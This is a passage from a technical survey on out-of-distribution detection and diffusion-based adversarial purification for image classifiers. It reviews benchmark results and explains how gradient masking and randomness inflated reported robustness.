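where s is the logistic function. The total loss is the usual classification loss plus β times this term. Energy depends on the overall level of the class scores, so the network can mark an input as unfamiliar without changing its class probabilities.

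Recent methods use text-to-image diffusion models to turn features, which can't be inspected by eye, into pictures. But nobody can write a prompt for an image that falls just outside the training data. Dream-OOD, which *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes, trains image features to match the diffusion model's text space, then samples new points in that space and decodes them into photorealistic outliers. BOOD also builds its outliers in feature space, and puts each one into the prompt in place of the class name.

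Other methods differ mainly in how they keep outliers close to the data:

- *Dream-Box* (2025) adds noise to the text embedding of a class name and replaces single objects in a scene, for systems that locate objects as well as name them.
- *RODEO* (2025) edits images with a diffusion model that works directly on pixels. Its developers found that outliers from Stable Diffusion and DreamBooth were too far from the training data, possibly because those models favour ordinary photographs.
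- Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GOOD*, steer the sampling with an existing classifier. At each step they push the image towards a lower log Σ exp(f(x)[y]), which JEM reads as log p(x) up to a constant.

Gao and colleagues report better detection after training on the generated outliers, as does *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*. Sastry and colleagues also report better detection without any outliers, using DiffAug, whose blurry images keep their original labels.

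### The two routes on the same benchmarks

The table lists AUROCs measured or compiled by Ren and colleagues and by Serrà and colleagues. The first dataset in each column is the familiar one. "Real outliers" refers to outlier exposure, a method by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that trains on an auxiliary set of real data instead of generated images.

| Detector | Clothing / digits | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | Known / new bacteria |
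|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density, autoregressive | 0.089 | 0.095 | 0.526 | 0.626 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.994 | 0.930 | – | 0.755 |
| Complexity correction, Glow | 0.998 | 0.950 | 0.736 | – |
| Density trained with real outliers | – | 0.758 | 0.685 | – |
| Classifier, highest probability | 0.734 | 0.910 | – | 0.634 |
| Average of 20 classifiers | 0.857 | 0.946 | – | 0.695 |
| Classifier trained on corrupted images | 0.904 | 0.809 | – | 0.669 |
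| Classifier trained with real outliers | – | 0.984 | 0.933 | – |

The corrections make densities competitive on house numbers, but an ordinary classifier already does nearly as well there. On CIFAR-100, the harder test, outlier training does far better. Even when trained with real outliers, a density scores well below a classifier trained with them on both CIFAR-100 and house numbers. The density has a clear advantage on bacteria, where the new classes are close relatives of the known ones, and it needs no labels.

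These models are old, but newer ones have not settled the matter. Among density methods, *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) still seeks to reduce the problem in flows. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes existing corrections for basing each decision on one or a few numbers. Its method compares likelihoods at every node of a probabilistic circuit, a model that computes exact densities from sums and products. However, it tests batches rather than single inputs.

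Classifiers have a different weakness. They learn only features that separate the known classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tried to detect dogs by the distance between features, which gave an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. With confidence thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, 14 ImageNet models also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. There is no general theoretical guarantee that unfamiliar inputs can be detected, although *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) finds that weaker guarantees are often possible.

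Outlier training helps mainly with inputs that resemble the outliers. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to classify keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A text-to-image model can supply a wider range of outliers, but someone still has to choose that range.

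Training a classifier to be cautious can also make it less accurate on inputs that do have a correct label. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with real outliers, and it became better at detecting most kinds of new class, but its accuracy on corrupted and otherwise shifted images of the old classes fell by more than 10%. A road-sign classifier trained this way might well reject the chest X-ray but misread the snowy sign. Anyone who adds outliers, real or generated, should therefore measure accuracy on shifted inputs as well as detection.

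## Cleaning inputs with a generative model and testing such defences

A system can purify every input with a generative model before passing it to an ordinary classifier, instead of rejecting suspicious inputs. The classifier needs no retraining, and the engineer doesn't have to guess which attack to prepare for. In *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe most purifiers as striking a balance between making the image more probable under p(x) and keeping it close enough to the input that it still shows the same thing.

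### From GANs to diffusion models

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, use a GAN, which turns a short random vector z into an image G(z). For each input x, the system searches for the vector that minimises

‖G(z) − x‖²

and classifies G(z) instead of x. The search starts from ten random vectors and takes 200 steps of gradient descent from each. A GAN trained on clean images should be unable to produce the attacker's changes, so the closest image in its range should lack them. If the GAN can't produce some clean images either, accuracy on those suffers too.

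On MNIST, a single-step attack that could change each pixel by 0.3 reduced an undefended network's accuracy from 99.7% to 21.7%, while the same network with Defense-GAN kept 98.8%. However, the paper's other results suggest that this attack was failing, because attackers who couldn't see inside the defended system and computed their attack on a substitute network reduced accuracy further, to between 91% and 93%. The gap was wider on Fashion-MNIST, where accuracy was 88% against an attacker with full knowledge of the system and 48% to 59% against one using a substitute. An attacker with full knowledge can also run the substitute attack, so 88% can't be the true robustness.

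Accuracy also depended on the length of the search. Under the full-knowledge attack, it rose from 94.7% with 25 search steps to 98.8% with 200. Under a substitute attack, it fell once the search ran too long, because G(z) began to reproduce part of the perturbation. A longer search therefore let more of the perturbation through, yet it made the full-knowledge attack look weaker because the attack's gradient had to pass back through every step. Samangouei and colleagues count the difficulty of computing this gradient as a strength of the method, but it is gradient masking.

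PixelDefend purifies inputs with an autoregressive model (*DiffAttack*, 2023). It searches for a more probable image within a fixed distance of the input. It goes through the image one value at a time, choosing the most probable value in the allowed range given those already cleaned. If a pixel value is 120 and may change by up to 16, the cleaned value is the most probable one between 104 and 136. The range has to be wide enough to undo the attack but narrow enough to preserve the picture. Autoregressive models tend to give plain images the highest density, so raising p(x) probably also removes some real detail.

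Weili Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure, the standard diffusion purifier, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). It has two steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the input, up to a chosen level t.
2. Run the diffusion model's reverse process from level t back to a clean image, and classify the result.

DiffPure adds noise to the input, which should drown out the perturbation, and the reverse process should then restore a natural image. According to the paper, purification is too slow for real-time use, and DiffPure can't repair colour corruptions because diffusion models are sensitive to colour.

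### Choosing the noise level

Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place. On CIFAR-10, a common choice is t = 100 out of 1,000 steps, which gives ᾱₜ ≈ 0.9 with the standard schedule. With pixel values from −1 to 1, the noise then has a standard deviation of 0.32, while an attack at 8/255 shifts each pixel by about 0.06. The perturbation survives because it is coordinated across all 3,072 values, while the noise is independent at each one. Along the direction of a full-strength perturbation, the attacked image is still about ten standard deviations from the clean one. The noise's standard deviation doesn't match the perturbation's size in that direction until about t = 500, when the original image has 28% of its contrast left.

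DiffPure's theory shows that attacked and clean images become harder to tell apart as noise increases. Images of different classes, such as cats and dogs, also become harder to tell apart, and too much noise erases the class. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, call the result purification error and illustrate it with data clustered around −1 and 1. Suppose the reverse process returns each noisy point to the nearer cluster. At ᾱₜ = 0.9, a point that started at 1 ends up at −1 about once in 750 times. At ᾱₜ = 0.5, which means more noise, this happens 16% of the time.

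Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured how robustness depends on the noise level t when the attacker knows the random noise the purifier will use. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 0.1% at t = 10, 8.6% at t = 50, 23.7% at t = 100 and 35.3% at t = 150. At t = 100, purification had already lowered accuracy on clean images to 86%.

Zhang and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off by also pushing the image towards higher classifier confidence, which keeps it away from decision boundaries. They report 73.05% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Nguyen and colleagues object to classifier guidance because, if the attack has already fooled the classifier, it increases confidence in the wrong class.

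### How DiffPure's 71% fell

Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure had about 71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255, which rivalled the best adversarial training of the time. An attack on DiffPure needs the gradient of the whole purification process, and storing every intermediate step to compute it takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient from the final image. They call the result a full gradient, but Du, Hill and Cai (2026) point out in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* that it is an approximation.

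Du and colleagues save the image after each step and recompute the steps one at a time while working backwards. This gives the exact gradient, keeps memory use constant and about doubles the running time. The table compares their result with earlier ones, including those of Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim (2023) and of Yiming Liu and colleagues, who controlled the purifier's randomness as Liu and Wei did. The tests differ somewhat in classifiers, images and versions of DiffPure.

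| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original tests, adjoint gradients | 70.64% and 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim, full gradients | 46.84% |
| Chen and colleagues, exact gradients | 44.53% |
| Du and colleagues, exact gradients | 42.75% |
| Liu and Wei, known randomness | 23.7% |
| Yiming Liu and colleagues, known randomness | 16.8% |

The drop was much smaller for ℓ2 attacks of length 0.5, where Chen and colleagues lowered the figure from 80.60% to 75.59%. They found that attacks couldn't make the diffusion model turn a picture into one of another class, but purification left part of the perturbation in place, and the ordinary classifier that followed was fragile enough to be fooled by what remained.

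In Liu and Wei's measurements, purification moved attacked images further from the clean originals, increasing the average Euclidean distance from 1.08 to 3.64. Compression protects the classifier. With the random noise held fixed, purification reduced the distance of a set of slightly different inputs from their centre from about 1.00 to 0.24. At that rate, an attack of 8/255 acts like one of about 2/255, which an ordinary network still can't resist. The undefended CIFAR-10 network of Sohn and colleagues kept only 16.9% accuracy at 2/255, not far from the 23.7% in the table. However, Liu and Wei measured the compression with random changes, and an attacker can look for changes that shrink less.

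Adversarial training with images generated by a diffusion model has achieved robust accuracy of between 63% and at least 71% on CIFAR-10. Using a diffusion model to clean inputs gave about 43%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without generated images. Purification compares better on attacks that the defender didn't prepare for. Under the ℓ2 attack, DiffPure's accuracy was 75.59%, compared with 69.73% for a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

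### What randomness hides

The 42.75% and the 23.7% measure different things. Du and colleagues attacked DiffPure's average behaviour over its random noise, whereas Liu and Wei used the same random draws for the attack and the test, which made the purifier a fixed function. Their attack left 23.7% accuracy in that setting. With fresh noise at test time, it left 71.9%, or 59.3% when it averaged gradients over several draws.

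The averaged attack is weaker than an attack on the actual draw because it finds a change that works against many draws on average, whereas the test uses a single draw. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.17 with the best attack on the actual draw, compared with 0.08 between attacks on two unrelated draws. Liu and Wei conclude that most of the reported robustness was gradient masking caused by randomness. However, their averaged attack wasn't the strongest available, since others got below 47% the same way. The part due to randomness is therefore probably nearer 20 points than the 48 they report.

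Whether that part is real protection depends on how the system runs. An attacker usually can't know the noise in advance, but can often try again. If an image fools the classifier on one draw in ten, submitting it ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The defender can prevent this by averaging the predictions over many draws. In the tests by Du and colleagues, averaging over 50 draws raised clean accuracy from 89.00% to 93.33% and lowered robust accuracy from 45.69% to 42.75%. Averaging makes the classifier return its majority answer more consistently, whether that answer is right or wrong. If the random seed is predictable, robust accuracy would probably be closer to 23.7%.

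On ImageNet at 4/255, fixing the randomness lowered accuracy under attack from 63.7% to 29.5%. The 29.5% is probably still too high, because Liu and Wei used approximate gradients in that test. Du and colleagues used exact gradients and fresh noise, and got 22% for a ResNet-50 with purified inputs and 34% for a larger network, on 100 images each.

### Approximate gradients

BPDA approximates gradients by treating the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this gives a usable gradient for blurring and JPEG compression because they change an image only a little. A diffusion purifier alters even clean images considerably, so the approximate gradient points the wrong way.

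Du and colleagues measured how much this matters. The table gives robust accuracy on 510 CIFAR-10 images, with every gradient averaged over 20 draws.

| Purifier | BPDA | Exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 86.08% | 41.76% |
| Diffusion purifier with discrete steps | 76.47% | 35.48% |
| Energy-based purifier | 49.80% | 6.08% |

The energy-based purifier takes 1,500 small, noisy steps towards lower energy. Mitch Hill, one of the three authors, had developed it with other colleagues and reported 54.90% robust accuracy in 2021. The retest used a version with smoother activation functions, so 49.80% is the fairer starting point, but this doesn't change the conclusion. The Robust Diffusion Classifier's 75.67% also relies on BPDA.

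An attack can also lose the gradient by accident. CLIPure cleans an image by gradient descent on an objective computed with CLIP. One step of such a method is

x′ = x − η · ∇L(x),

where L is the purifier's objective and η the step size. If the input changes, the gradient ∇L(x) changes too, so an exact attack needs second derivatives. Standard software drops this dependence unless told to keep it. Each step then seems to pass changes in the input straight through, which is the same assumption that BPDA makes. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, repeated the evaluation with the dependence restored, and CLIPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.1% to 0.0%.

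### Purifiers from 2026

TARO, which Wesego and Rooshenas propose in the same paper, denoises the input at a low and a high noise level. Heavy denoising removes more of the attack and light denoising keeps more detail, so the method starts from the heavily denoised version u_c and adds back detail from the lightly denoised version u_f:

target = u_c + γ · (u_f − u_c).

It moves the image towards this target and repeats. A γ of about 1.5 worked best against ℓ∞ attacks.

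In the main test, TARO kept 88.27% accuracy at 8/255, but the attack approximated the gradient through the purifier in a single step. Under AutoAttack with the full gradient, run on 128 images, accuracy was 71.09%. The main results had already given reason to doubt the higher figure. TARO scored only 69.21% under ℓ2 attacks of length 0.5, although an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 can move an image more than three times as far. The ℓ∞ attack damages DiffPure far more than the ℓ2 attack does.

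A second version adds a model of adversarial perturbations, trained on examples of attacks. It kept 87.50% accuracy in the full-gradient test. This would put it far above every adversarially trained network and close to the plateau near 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues predicted, so the result needs to be checked independently on many more images. This version also loses one advantage of purification, because the defender again has to choose which attacks to train on.

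Nguyen and colleagues' method, NADD, adds much more noise than DiffPure and applies a correction during denoising to keep the result near the original image. It needs only 29 steps on ImageNet, so an attacker can compute exact gradients through all of them. It takes 1.08 seconds per image, compared with 46.98 for the previous best purifier, and kept 44.23% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. They call this a record for both purification and adversarial training, but the best ImageNet network in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* reached 56.42% at the same limit. They also suggest that the extra noise helps by misleading gradient-based attacks. A test in which the attacker knows the random noise would show how much of the 44.23% depends on this effect.

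Purification has also been applied to audio and text, with tests of varying strength. A defence in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) first decides whether a recording needs cleaning. The researchers included that decision in their attack, but they used BPDA, which is unreliable for diffusion purifiers. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) found no published attack that had defeated either of the two main diffusion purifiers for text. It describes such attacks as an open gap, so the lack of a successful one isn't evidence that the purifiers are robust.

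### Checks for defences that compute at prediction time

The same problems can affect any defence that runs a generative model on each input, including diffusion classifiers and detectors. Six checks catch most of them:

1. Attack the whole system, on the assumption that the attacker knows how it works. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested ways of cleaning the web pages that AI agents read. JPEG compression kept 40.0% accuracy against an attacker who didn't know about it and 8.3% against one who did. A large gap like this means that the defence depends on secrecy.
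2. Use exact gradients where possible. Where they are out of reach, compare the approximation with the exact gradient on a shortened version of the defence. If accuracy is much higher under the approximate attack, the approximation is hiding weaknesses, and it may hide more as the defence gets longer.
3. Average over the defence's randomness, and increase the number of draws until accuracy stops falling. *DIGN* (2026) reports 74.90% for a noise-based defence with 5 draws, 70.33% with 20 and 68.67% with 30. Accuracy was still falling, so even the last figure is too high. *AMRM-Pure* sets a reasonable standard with 200 attack steps, 20 draws and exact gradients. A further test with the randomness fixed shows how much protection remains without it.
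4. Raise the allowed perturbation until accuracy reaches zero. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. If accuracy levels off well above that, the attack has stopped working.
5. Check that stronger attacks do more damage. Many small steps should beat one large step, full knowledge should beat a substitute network, and a suite of attacks should beat each of its members. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, one classifier kept 72.38% accuracy under a single-step attack and 81.27% under a ten-step attack, about the same as on clean images. The ten-step attack had evidently failed, and AutoAttack reduced the same classifier to 4%.
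6. Test enough images. When Du and colleagues attacked DiffPure on only 60 images, three runs scored with one random draw per image gave 48%, 57% and 58%. Averaging over 50 draws narrowed the spread to between 55% and 58%, but that is still about 15 points above their result on 510 images. Averaging reduces the noise from the defence, not the error from a small or unrepresentative sample.

Randomness can also make an attack look too strong. If researchers count an attack as successful as soon as one random draw leads to a misclassification, they include some misclassifications that happened by chance. Du and colleagues rescored one attack on DiffPure with 50 fresh draws per image, and robust accuracy rose from the published 46.88% to 61.57%. Choosing the adversarial image first and then scoring it on new draws avoids this error.

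Passing all six checks doesn't prove that a defence is robust, since an attack designed for its particular weakness may still succeed, as happened to deep Bayes.

### Why RobustBench leaves these defences out

RobustBench excludes three kinds of defence, and Croce and colleagues give a separate reason for each. The strongest standard attacks don't work on defences with zero gradients, and the substitutes have to be adapted to each defence. Randomness makes gradients noisy and changes what robust accuracy means, because the same image can be classified correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. When a defence runs an optimisation loop at prediction time, exact gradients take a great deal of computation or are impractical to obtain, so testers have to design a loss by hand for each defence.

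Croce and colleagues accept that the rule may bias the leaderboard and promise to relax it if a reliable standard test appears. Du and colleagues compute exact gradients with constant memory, which removes one obstacle, but each attack can still take days.

Under the rule, EB-JDAT could be listed, but the Robust Diffusion Classifier and classifiers that convert images into discrete tokens could not. A plain diffusion classifier with its noise fixed in advance would satisfy all three conditions, but each prediction takes 9.76 seconds and each gradient perhaps three times as long. At that speed, a single 100-step attack on the 10,000 test images would take one GPU almost a year.

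A generative classifier's absence from the leaderboard is therefore no evidence that it is fragile, but its published score can't be compared directly with the ranked ones either. Ranked by its published 91.1%, for example, CLIPure would have led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard by almost 16 points. Every robust accuracy is an upper bound, and the bound is usually much tighter for an adversarially trained network, because the standard attacks work well on it. A fairer comparison would be to test both systems on the same images, with the strongest known attack on each.
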